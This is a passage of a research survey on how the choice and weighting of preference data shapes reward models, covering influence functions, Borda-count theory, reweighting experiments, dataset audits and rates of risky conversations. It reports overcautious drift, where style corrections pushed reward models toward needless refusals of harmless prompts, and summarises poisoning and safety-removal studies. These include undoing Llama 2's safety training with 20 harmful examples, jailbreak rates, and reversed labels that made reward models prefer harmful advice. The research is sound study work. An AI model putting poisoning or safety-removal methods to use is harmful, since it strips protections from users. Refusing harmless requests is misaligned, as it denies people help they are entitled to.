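The derivation assumes a model at the exact minimum of a loss that curves upwards in every direction, and language models meet neither condition. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) reports an earlier finding by Bae and colleagues that practical influence scores can estimate how a model would respond if it had to stay near its current parameters and predictions, rather than the effect of deleting an example and retraining. That estimate may still be useful for choosing data, but it differs from what a developer will observe after deleting 10,000 pairs and retraining from scratch. The same paper studies learners whose choices affect their future data. RLHF has this property because the reward model influences which answers it must score later.

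*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) scaled influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found the estimates competitive with those of iterative methods that need much more computation. Because those methods compute the same formula, the comparison supports the arithmetic but doesn't test whether the formula predicts the effect of changing the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the results of actually deleting or upweighting data.

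These experiments are difficult partly because retraining is random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that two runs on the same dataset can give different models, so the variation between runs can hide the effect of one preference pair. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) removes this variation by resuming from a stored state with the data in the same order, but still finds that the validity of the influence scores depends on the training recipe. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, instead account for the randomness in the influence estimate, and report that their method reliably found poisoned examples that had shifted the opinions a model expressed.

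In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one small language model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a mention of two related facts. For the cases that only the first model got right, they checked whether the ten most influential sentences had the property. Up to 86 per cent did for one construction. The figure was up to 51 per cent for two others, 30 per cent for reflexive pronouns, and 26 to 35 per cent for facts, depending on the corpus. Even the lower figures are far better than chance in a search through five million sentences, and many of the other retrieved sentences were indirectly relevant. But a developer who assumed that the top ten sentences caused a behaviour would often be wrong about most of them.

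Of the three methods Sindlinger and colleagues used, gradient similarity was always the weakest, and K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, was the most consistent. For reflexive pronouns and words such as "anymore", the scores worked properly only when they subtracted a training sentence's influence on the incorrect version of an example from its influence on the correct version. Preference pairs already include this contrast, because their gradient is a difference between two answers. The experiments used one random seed and models far smaller than current ones.

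Li and colleagues report the most worrying result for rare high-stakes cases. They undid Llama 2 7B's safety training by fine-tuning it on 20 harmful examples mixed with different numbers of harmless ones. They then measured how often the training example that each method ranked highest for a harmful response was one of those 20.

| Method | 50% harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
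| Gradient similarity | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA, an iterative Hessian method | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

When 8 per cent of the examples are harmful, picking one at random would work as well as DataInf and much better than the other two influence methods. With another model, Mistral 7B, the influence methods found a harmful example 10 to 21 per cent of the time at the same ratio, a little better than chance. An 8 per cent share is also hundreds of times larger than the one in 10,000 in the earlier examples.

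This seems to contradict Min and colleagues, who used DataInf to find the wrong labels that made up 4 to 7 per cent of their data and did much better than distance-based detectors, but the tasks differ. Li and colleagues were looking for examples on a harmful topic, a task very well suited to comparing representations. Min and colleagues were looking for wrong labels, which leave the text of both answers unchanged. They also averaged over many target pairs, while Li and colleagues scored against one response at a time. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that scoring against single examples favours similar wording over similar meaning, and instead score training data against directions in the model that represent a concept.

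For a dangerous topic, a developer might use representation similarity to find the few relevant pairs in the pool, then use influence scores or human reviewers to check their labels. None of these studies tried that combination on preference data, and a similarity search would miss pairs that appear to be about something else but still make the reward model worse on the dangerous topic.

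## How the choice of data changes the values learned

When raters disagree, the choice of preference pairs can decide which answer a reward model scores higher. Suppose that on borderline requests, group A prefers refusal to help in 90 per cent of comparisons and group B does so in 30 per cent. If each group supplies half the data, refusal wins 60 per cent of the time, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model scores it ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405 points above help. If A supplies 10 per cent and B supplies 90 per cent, refusal wins 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36 per cent of the time, and the gap becomes −0.575. The model now scores help higher, although neither group's preferences have changed. This happens whenever A supplies less than one third of the data.

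Training a policy makes the difference much larger. If the starting policy refuses half the time and the penalty constant β is 0.1, as in the earlier example of an overrated answer, the best policy under the first reward model refuses about 98 per cent of the time, and the best policy under the second about 0.3 per cent. Each reward model fits its own raters correctly, so testing its accuracy on more labels from those raters would not reveal a problem.

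If A makes up 10 per cent of users and the evenly split dataset records who judged each pair, a developer can weight A's pairs by 0.2 and B's by 1.8, which produces the 36 per cent figure. This assumes that every user should count equally. That rule is reasonable but not the only one, since a borderline answer can affect people who never use the assistant.

Selecting pairs by topic can accidentally change the mix of raters. Suppose group A supplied 80 per cent of the medical pairs and 20 per cent of the coding pairs, group B supplied the rest, and each group prefers refusal at the same rate in both subjects. Overall, raters prefer refusal in 78 per cent of the medical comparisons and 42 per cent of the coding ones. A developer who keeps only coding pairs to match a coding assistant also gives group B most of the influence over what the reward model learns about refusals. A target set can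 have a similar effect, as in the experiment where a few hundred of Alice's labels changed Bob's labelling standard.

### Pooled preferences as a vote count

With only two answers, pooling comparisons amounts to majority rule. For more than two, *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to the alternatives. The result applies to data with "hidden context", the paper's term for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed.

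The proof starts from the point where training can no longer reduce the loss. Leaving out regularisation, every answer a then satisfies

sum over other answers c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over other answers c of p(a, c),

where p(a, c) is the share of raters who choose a over c. The left side is the total of the win rates that the model predicts for a, and it rises with a's score. An answer with a higher total of actual win rates therefore needs a higher score.

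A Borda count does not account for how much each person cares. In an example from the same paper, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of customers lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20 per cent gain 10, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2. But the information loses 80 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 points below the alternative.

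Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned ranking matches average benefit if disagreement has the same spread for every answer and is independent between answers. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because customers disagree about it far more than about other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data, because a student who would gain 10 units and a student who would gain 0.1 give the same label.

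An advantage of the Borda count is that it limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, because it replaces each person's benefit from an answer with that answer's percentile among all the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the most extreme group could be dangerous. A developer who wants the strength of preferences to count would have to collect ratings of how much an answer matters, and raters could exaggerate those.

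The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, uniformly random pairs of answers, and a separate score for each answer, which training can set freely. None of these holds in practice. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that the equivalence may fail if some pairs of candidates meet more often than others, which will usually happen when a method selects individual pairs. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an error bound for estimated Borda scores. With three possible answers, the rarest of which makes up 1 per cent of those sampled, the bound holds with 95 per cent confidence only after about 3,800 comparisons. Preference datasets often have only one or a few comparisons per prompt, so a reward model must carry over what it learned from other prompts.

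*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a related objection from Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast number of related answers and changes while developers collect data. The Borda result is therefore best read as describing the scores that minimise the training loss when the network is flexible enough. In a one-dimensional simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from average benefit.

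### The other answers in the dataset

An answer's average win rate depends on which answers it is compared with, so the ranking can change even if the raters stay the same. Suppose a user asks about a medicine, and the dataset contains a plain answer, an answer with one warning, and an answer with many warnings. Sixty per cent of raters dislike warnings and rank the three in that order. The other 40 per cent prefer the answer with one warning, then the one with many, then the plain one.

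| Comparison | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| Plain against one warning | 60% |
| Plain against buried in warnings | 60% |
| One warning against buried in warnings | 100% |

The plain answer beats each of the other two. But if all three are equally common, the answer with one warning gets the highest score, because it wins 70 per cent of its comparisons on average and the plain answer wins 60 per cent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists this failure to rank the head-to-head winner first among the known faults of Borda counts.

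Let q be the share of buried answers among those sampled for comparison. The plain answer's win rate against a randomly drawn answer, minus the single warning's, is 0.1 − 0.5q, so the reward model favours the plain answer when q is below 20 per cent and the single warning when q is above it. A developer who discards pairs with buried answers, because the current assistant no longer writes them, can therefore reverse the ranking of the other two answers.

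Raters could change which answer ranks first by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent who like plain answers pretended to prefer buried answers to single warnings, the single warning's average win rate would fall from 70 to 40 per cent and the plain answer would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite this incentive to misreport as a weakness of preference learning in general.

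This is an example of the result mentioned earlier from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model can depend on which policy wrote the answers. If a policy writes both answers in every pair, that model correctly predicts each answer's average win rate against the policy, but it may get individual comparisons wrong. If it gets even one wrong, some other policy that can write all the same answers will lead to different best-fitting scores. The proof constructs this second policy by halving the probability of every answer except one and giving that one the rest. The two models must predict average win rates correctly against different mixtures of answers, so they cannot have the same scores.

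This proof also assumes unlimited data and a separate score for each answer. The dependence on the policy disappears if a single Bradley-Terry model fits every comparison exactly.

The same paper proposes using a preference model instead. This model takes two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its predictions don't depend on how often each answer appears in the data, but with limited data they can be less accurate for rare answers. Developers then train a policy to reach the Nash equilibrium, where no other policy's answers would be preferred to its own more than half the time.

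The equilibrium also reacts more smoothly to changes in the rater pool. In one of the paper's examples, three types of rater each have one firm preference but are indifferent between most answers. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third 3 to 2.

| Share of each type of rater | Best policy under a reward model | Nash equilibrium (answers 1, 2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
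| 32%, 34%, 34% | Always answer 1 | 34%, 34%, 32% |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | Always answer 2 | 33%, 33%, 34% |

Changing the first type's share by two percentage points replaces one answer with another under the reward model but barely affects the equilibrium. This smoothness depends on the three preferences forming a cycle. The example of refusal and help has only two answers, so without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the equilibrium always gives the answer the majority prefers. The preference model would still predict 60 per cent for one rater mix and 36 per cent for the other.

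On summarization, one version of the method beat an ordinary RLHF policy in 59.8 per cent of comparisons judged by a larger language model. The researchers say they did not intend the experiments to establish which approach is better, because the two rely on different learned models.

### Keeping groups and instructions apart

Another response to the Borda result is to train a separate reward model for each group instead of pooling the data. The models for groups A and B would learn gaps of +2.20 and −0.85 regardless of each group's size in the data, provided each group had enough pairs. Zhao and colleagues took this approach when they trained specialised reward models for each group on the DSP benchmark. An assistant that knows which group a user belongs to could then use the matching model.

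If the system must give everyone the same answer, the developer still has to combine the models, and the rule for combining them can change the answer. Suppose A makes up 30 per cent of the population. Pooling the comparisons gives refusal 48 per cent of the votes, so help wins. Averaging the two models' scores gives refusal a lead of 0.07, because A's preference is stronger. Training separate models lets the developer see this choice, which pooling makes automatically.

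Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method for cases where nobody recorded the groups. Their distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large standard deviation suggests that raters disagree about the answer or followed different instructions.

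An experiment on HH-RLHF directly measured how the choice of data changes the balance between caution and help. Anthropic asked for some of this dataset's labels based on helpfulness and others based on harmlessness. Reward models were trained on either half of the data or on both, then given jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around safety training), each with one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful response higher.

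| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious scoring | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Range of score categories | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious scoring | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

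Among the ordinary models, switching from harmlessness to helpfulness labels raised the jailbreak rate by almost 49 points. The harmlessness model judged ordinary helpfulness no better than chance. The two halves of HH-RLHF also differ in their prompts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labelling instructions.

The distributional models did worse than the ordinary pooled model until Siththaranjan and colleagues switched to cautious scoring, which uses the bottom 1 per cent of each answer's range instead of its average. The better of the distributional models then cut the jailbreak rate from 25.1 to 13.4 per cent, though its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower than the ordinary model's. The method worked well as a measure of disagreement. The share of score variation that the model could explain from the text was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels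 and 0.53 for the two combined.

Cautious scoring is a choice of values because it gives a near-veto to whichever raters object most. That is appropriate for instructions on making weapons. For the Pell Grant, it could suppress information that a minority badly needs if the majority's mild dislike produces a low enough score. The published test had no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it didn't measure how often cautious scoring would favour needless refusals.

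### Weights aimed at a chosen change

*Patterning in Practice* reports the most detailed experiment on how reweighting changes a reward model's judgements. The experiment targeted style. Reward models tend to overrate long, heavily formatted answers, partly because raters chose the longer answer in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs in open datasets. The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, an open Google language model, as a reward model on 74,508 pairs from the public Skywork dataset. They then calculated a weight for each pair that should reduce the preference for style, and retrained from the original language model.

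RM-Bench, the benchmark used to measure the bias, presents each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the two answers have the same style in the Normal split, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in the Hard split. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 87.6 per cent on Easy and 42.4 per cent on Hard, so it often scored a more elaborate incorrect answer above the correct one.

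The weights depend on susceptibilities, which play the same role as influence scores but do not need a Hessian. The researchers drew 400 slightly altered copies of the trained reward model, using a random process that favours copies with a low training loss. Across these copies,

susceptibility = −covariance(loss on a benchmark split, loss on the training pair − average training loss).

If the copies that do well on a training pair also tend to do well on the Hard split, the susceptibility is negative, and giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The susceptibilities for the three splits form a matrix χ with one row per split and one column per training pair.

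Next, the researchers chose a target for how the three losses should change: +2 for Easy, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard. Many sets of weights could achieve this. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse picks the one with the smallest sum of squared changes:

weight = 1 + α × [χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹ × target],

where α sets the strength. A simplified example has four training pairs, two losses, and a target of +1 for Easy and −1 for Hard.

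| Training pair | Effect on Easy loss | Effect on Hard loss | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is mainly longer | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Preferred answer is shorter and correct | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Preferred answer is better, same length | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong label, same length | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The changes add up to exactly the target. The wrong label keeps its full weight because removing it would lower both losses, which is not part of the target.

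In the real experiment, 5.3 per cent of the weights were negative. For these roughly 3,900 pairs, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers before training, which importance weighting never does. The swap only approximates a negative weight, because it multiplies the intended gradient by e^m, where m is how much higher the model already scores the originally preferred answer. A pair the model has learned confidently therefore gets a much larger gradient than the formula prescribes.

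The retrained models had these average accuracies over five random seeds. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark whose prompts were not used to calculate the weights.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Weights from 3 losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Weights from 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

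With weights from three losses, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and the overall score fell by 0.4, which is within the noise. On average, the reward model therefore recognised correct answers about as well as before, but it made different mistakes. Style influenced it less, so it did better when style favoured the wrong answer and worse when style favoured the right one. The change was largest in chat, where Hard accuracy rose from 29.9 to 65.9 per cent, and almost absent in coding.

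The researchers also tried a cruder correction, setting weights from the difference in word counts alone, at a matching overall scale, and retraining once. It did worse. Hard accuracy rose to 72.0 per cent but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3 per cent, so the model now had the opposite bias. Its RewardBench 2 score dropped by 9.4 points. The researchers did not tune this baseline, and a milder version might have done better.

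The weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B also raised Hard accuracy for other sizes of the same model, by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 points at 27 billion. On Llama 3.1 8B the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Reusing the weights avoids repeating a calculation that took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors.

The main weakness is that RM-Bench supplied both the target and the test. The researchers also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and strength, so neither benchmark is fully independent. The formula is accurate only for small changes in the weights, and these changes were large, so the evidence that it still found a useful direction comes from the experiment rather than the theory.

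### How a correction for length favoured refusal

Although the overall score held steady, accuracy dropped sharply on one type of prompt. RM-Bench includes 157 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to answer rather than refuse. On these prompts, accuracy in the Easy split fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent.

The researchers suspected pairs in which raters had preferred a long answer to a short refusal, so they searched the Skywork data for phrases typical of refusals. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer had more than twice as many words. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27 per cent of them had their labels reversed. Nearly all came from the harmless but suspiciously worded prompts in WildGuard,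 a safety dataset, and these were the pairs that taught the reward model not to refuse such requests.

Length accounts for about 60 per cent of the reduction in the weights of pairs with a rejected refusal. Pairs with the same length imbalance but no rejected refusal had an average weight of 0.56. The remaining 0.29 of the reduction is specific to refusals, and the paper doesn't explain it further.

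To test the diagnosis, the researchers reset the weights of these 2,112 pairs to 1, left the other weights unchanged, and retrained. The table shows accuracy on the harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 96.3 | 92.2 | 74.9 |
| Weights from 3 losses | 52.2 | 75.4 | 89.1 |
| The same, with the 2,112 pairs restored | 83.0 | 87.7 | 92.8 |
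| Weights from 15 losses | 94.6 | 93.2 | 84.7 |

Restoring less than 3 per cent of the dataset reduced the Easy loss from 44.1 points to 13.3. This didn't weaken the correction for style, since Hard accuracy across the whole benchmark was still 14.6 points above the ordinary model's. The result is unusually good causal evidence that particular training pairs explain most of the Easy loss, although almost a third of it has some other cause.

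The Normal column helps to separate style from caution because it compares helpful answers and refusals written in the same style. If the weights had only made the reward model score elaborate answers lower, its accuracy in this column should not have fallen. It fell by 16.8 points, which suggests that the weights also moved the model towards refusing, although refusals may still be somewhat shorter than answers in the same style.

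The finer target used 15 losses, one for each split in each of five subject areas. In every area, the aim was to raise the Easy loss, keep the Normal loss unchanged and lower the Hard loss. Because harmless prompts with alarming wording were now a separate area, the calculation could account for them, and their Easy accuracy fell by only 1.7 points.

However, this target reversed 18.1 per cent of the labels, and the score on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. The target also reduced the weight of many pairs from Magpie Ultra, one of the largest sources, even though these pairs mostly lowered the losses in all three splits. They lowered the Easy loss most, and the target was set to raise that loss. Restoring the 2,112 pairs by hand lowered the RewardBench 2 score less, but someone had to notice the problem first, and the overall score alone would not have revealed it.

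### Narrow training data and judgement in other areas

A reward model fine-tuned for medical advice will also have to judge other subjects. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested how far a change in one area spreads. Earlier research had found that training a language model on narrow harmful examples can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment, and they looked for the same effect in reward models.

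Researchers fine-tuned two strong open reward models on 1,000 preference pairs about either medicine or personal finance, with the labels reversed so that the harmful advice was preferred. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The sound answer tells the parent to have a doctor examine the child that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to an emergency department. The two answers in each pair were similar in length and how often they hedged, so the reward models couldn't rely on those cues.

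As a control, Puri and Prakash trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was preferred. They tested every model on 799 new pairs of sound and harmful advice from eight areas. A different language model wrote these pairs, to rule out that the reward models had learned one writer's habits. They also built 800 pairs from eight open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer higher.

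| Reward model and test | Unmodified | Politeness control | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, advice | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Qwen, advice | 0% | 7.3% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| Llama, open-ended | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| Qwen, open-ended | 1.1% | 0.6% | 23.7% | 51.0% |

In the seven areas outside its training data, the Llama model preferred harmful advice 86.0 per cent of the time after medical training and 97.3 per cent after financial training. The effect of medical training varied by area, with the model preferring harmful advice in every pair on home safety but in only 55 per cent of pairs on relationships. Results on open-ended questions were weaker still, except on one about a user's husband, which resembles a request for advice.

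An ordinary benchmark would barely have shown the change. The two Llama models lost 4.8 and 5.3 points on RewardBench 2 and still scored higher than the unmodified Qwen model. They lost 6.6 and 11.0 points in its safety category, where their judgements became less accurate but did not reverse. Puri and Prakash conclude that the models learned something narrower than a general preference for harm.

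The control is more relevant to ordinary data selection, because a developer might well fine-tune on a narrow set of sound answers. Training the Llama model to prefer polite medical answers led it to prefer harmful advice in 9.5 per cent of all test pairs and 22 per cent of the medical ones. Updating all the model's parameters instead of a small adapter raised these figures to 19.4 and 40 per cent. The polite answers were also longer, less specific and more hedged, and the harmful answers in the test contained more hedging than the sound ones. A learned preference for hedging could therefore have contributed to the model's preference for harmful answers.

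Measurements inside the network are consistent with this. In the unmodified Llama model, the internal representations of sound and harmful answers were 27.6 degrees apart at the point where the model calculates its score. Narrow training on either harmful labels or politeness reduced this angle to about 4 degrees. After 10 of 63 training steps with harmful labels, most of the narrowing had happened, but the model still preferred sound advice in over 90 per cent of pairs. The harmful answers scored higher only after further training on harmful labels. The experiment doesn't establish that the narrowing is necessary for this reversal.

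Almost every result comes from a single run, and both reward models came from the same developer. All 1,000 harmful labels pointed the same way, with no correct pairs mixed in, so the experiment doesn't show how many such labels a larger dataset could contain without harming the reward model. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy against the altered reward models.

### Moral and political preferences

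These experiments measured changes in style, in the balance between caution and help, and in judgements of harmful advice. None measured a change in moral or political preference, meaning a change in which of two defensible positions the reward model scores higher. The nearest results come from Puri and Prakash's open-ended questions. Financial training led the Llama model to score the harmful answer higher in 18 per cent of pairs about what it would do as ruler of the world, and led the Qwen model to do so in 42 per cent. But each of those pairs set a harmful answer against a sound one, so the results are only weak evidence of how the models would score answers to questions on which reasonable people disagree.

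The theory gives good reason to expect such changes, because the reasoning in the refusal example applies equally to other subjects. To test this, researchers would need the same two groups of raters to label the same pairs of answers on contested questions. They could then vary each group's share of the training data, retrain the reward model, and check whether its preferences reverse at the predicted point. A reversal at a different point would mean that the network was generalising from other prompts in ways the vote-counting theory leaves out.

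## What preference datasets and deployed assistants show

Researchers can examine the labels they already have before collecting new ones on contested questions. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for identifying which qualities raters rewarded, without having to choose candidate qualities in advance. They applied it to seven public datasets, including Arena's votes and HH-RLHF, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

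### What the labels reward

The method has three steps:

1. Turn both answers in each pair into text embeddings and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then describes each difference using 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair.
2. Ask a language model to describe each feature in a few words after reading five pairs in which it is strong. A second language model uses that description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if those labels don't correlate with its actual values.
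3. Fit a logistic regression that estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length stays the same.

The first two steps find, without using the preference labels, what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the qualities in which the two answers differ. The third step finds expressed preferences, the qualities that raters chose.

A dataset can have the right prompts and still lack the right differences between answers. Raters for PRISM (the dataset, not the selection method of the same name) and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and on topics such as abortion they differed mainly in whether the model engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, so the answers differed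 in substance. Reweighting PRISM's pairs could not teach a reward model much about differences that rarely appear in those pairs.

The form of the labels also affects how many pairs of answers can be ranked. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), PRISM's raters scored each answer from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment's raters only picked their favourite of four. Scores for four answers can rank all six pairs, whereas a single favourite ranks only the three pairs that include it and leaves the order of the other answers unknown.

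The table gives some of the expressed preferences that Movva and colleagues found.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| Arena | Avoids sexual content | −14 points | 9% |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 points | 9% |
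| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 points | 13% |

Arena's voters and HH-RLHF's raters disagreed about whether an assistant should refuse dangerous requests. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with unsafe answers that voters preferred. A developer who mixes the two datasets combines opposite preferences about these requests, as in the earlier example of two groups of raters.

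A three-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original Arena votes scored 8.9 per cent on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Swapping the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature before training raised the score to 46.2 per cent, while accuracy on the other parts stayed within the margin of error. Importance weighting can't reverse labels in this way.

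The swap also changed Arena's ranking of chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points, and 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50. In one experiment, Driss and colleagues tuned weights to reproduce a ranking based on human votes. A developer who does much the same with Arena's votes also adopts the voters' dislike of refusals.

*Value Imprint* (2024) audits HH-RLHF and two other datasets using categories of human values instead of differences between answers. The most common values were "wisdom and knowledge" and "information seeking". These counts describe a dataset's general character, but a value that is common in both preferred and rejected answers does not train the reward model to favour it.

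### What an audit can't settle without retraining

An audit can find conflicts between datasets and identify the pairs responsible, but it can't determine what a reward model will learn from them. Community Alignment's raters strongly disfavoured answers about sustainability, yet 75 per cent of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues concluded from the pairs that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. A reward model trained on these labels might learn to penalise irrelevance, or to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. Both rules fit the labels, so the only way to find out which one a model learns is to train and test it.

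The regression also measures only correlation. Raters may dislike something that tends to accompany a feature rather than the feature itself, but Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn the feature anyway. Their features also miss about a third of what a reward model can learn from these datasets. On average, they predicted the preferred answer with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model and 0.5 for guessing.

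Rare high-stakes cases probably fall into that third. Each pair activates four of the 32 features, so the average feature appears in one pair in eight. The autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for something that occurs once in 10,000 pairs.

For more common qualities, an audit would be an easy way to check a selection method. A developer could run the first two steps on the pool and on the selected pairs to see whether the selection had removed most of the pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies. In *Patterning in Practice*, the weights of the refusal pairs fell to about a quarter of the average, and a comparison like this would probably have shown the drop before anyone retrained the model.

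### How often dangerous conversations occur

Developers have measured how often some rare, high-stakes conversations occur. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, or to make judgements or take actions that don't reflect their own values.

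| Source | What the classifier looked for | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | User active in a week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | Message | 0.01% |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | User active in a week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Message | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | User active in a week | 0.15% |
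| OpenAI | Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Message | 0.03% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | Conversation | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe vulnerability of the user | Conversation | about 0.3% |

These rates measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. OpenAI's rate for signs of psychosis or mania is seven times as high per weekly user as per message. If affected users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows these signs. The same calculation doesn't work for the two suicide figures, because only the message count includes implicit signs.

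The share of users affected also depends on the length of the window. If 0.15 per cent of users show signs of suicidal planning in any given week, the share over a year could be anything from 0.15 per cent, if they are always the same people, to 7.8 per cent, if they are different people every week.

For preference data, the rate per message is usually the relevant one, because each pair starts from a prompt. OpenAI reports signs of psychosis or mania in one in 10,000 messages, the same rate as the dangerous case in the earlier examples, so a random sample of 20,000 messages would contain about two. About 14 of 20,000 users would show these signs in a week, but a developer would have to search all 20,000 users' messages from that week to find them.

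According to Sharma and colleagues, ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly users, so even a rate of 0.15 per cent means over 1.2 million people.

Sampling rules can change what a rate means. For a later study of personal guidance, Anthropic drew a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. This filtering reduces the influence of heavy users, which suits a question about people but could hide a problem that mainly affects those who return many times a day.

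The risks are also concentrated in particular topics. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for at least one of their three kinds of harm in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development. Software development made up about 40 per cent of use, so a selection method that favours the most typical conversations would favour the topic with the least risk.

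### How classifier errors distort a small rate

Nobody can read a million conversations, so these rates all come from automated classifiers. If p is the true rate, then

flagged share = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate,

where recall is the share of dangerous messages that the classifier catches. The next table assumes a true rate of 0.01 per cent and a recall of 90 per cent.

| False-alarm rate | Flagged share | Flags that are correct |
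|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.109% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.019% | 47% |
| 0.001% | 0.010% | 90% |

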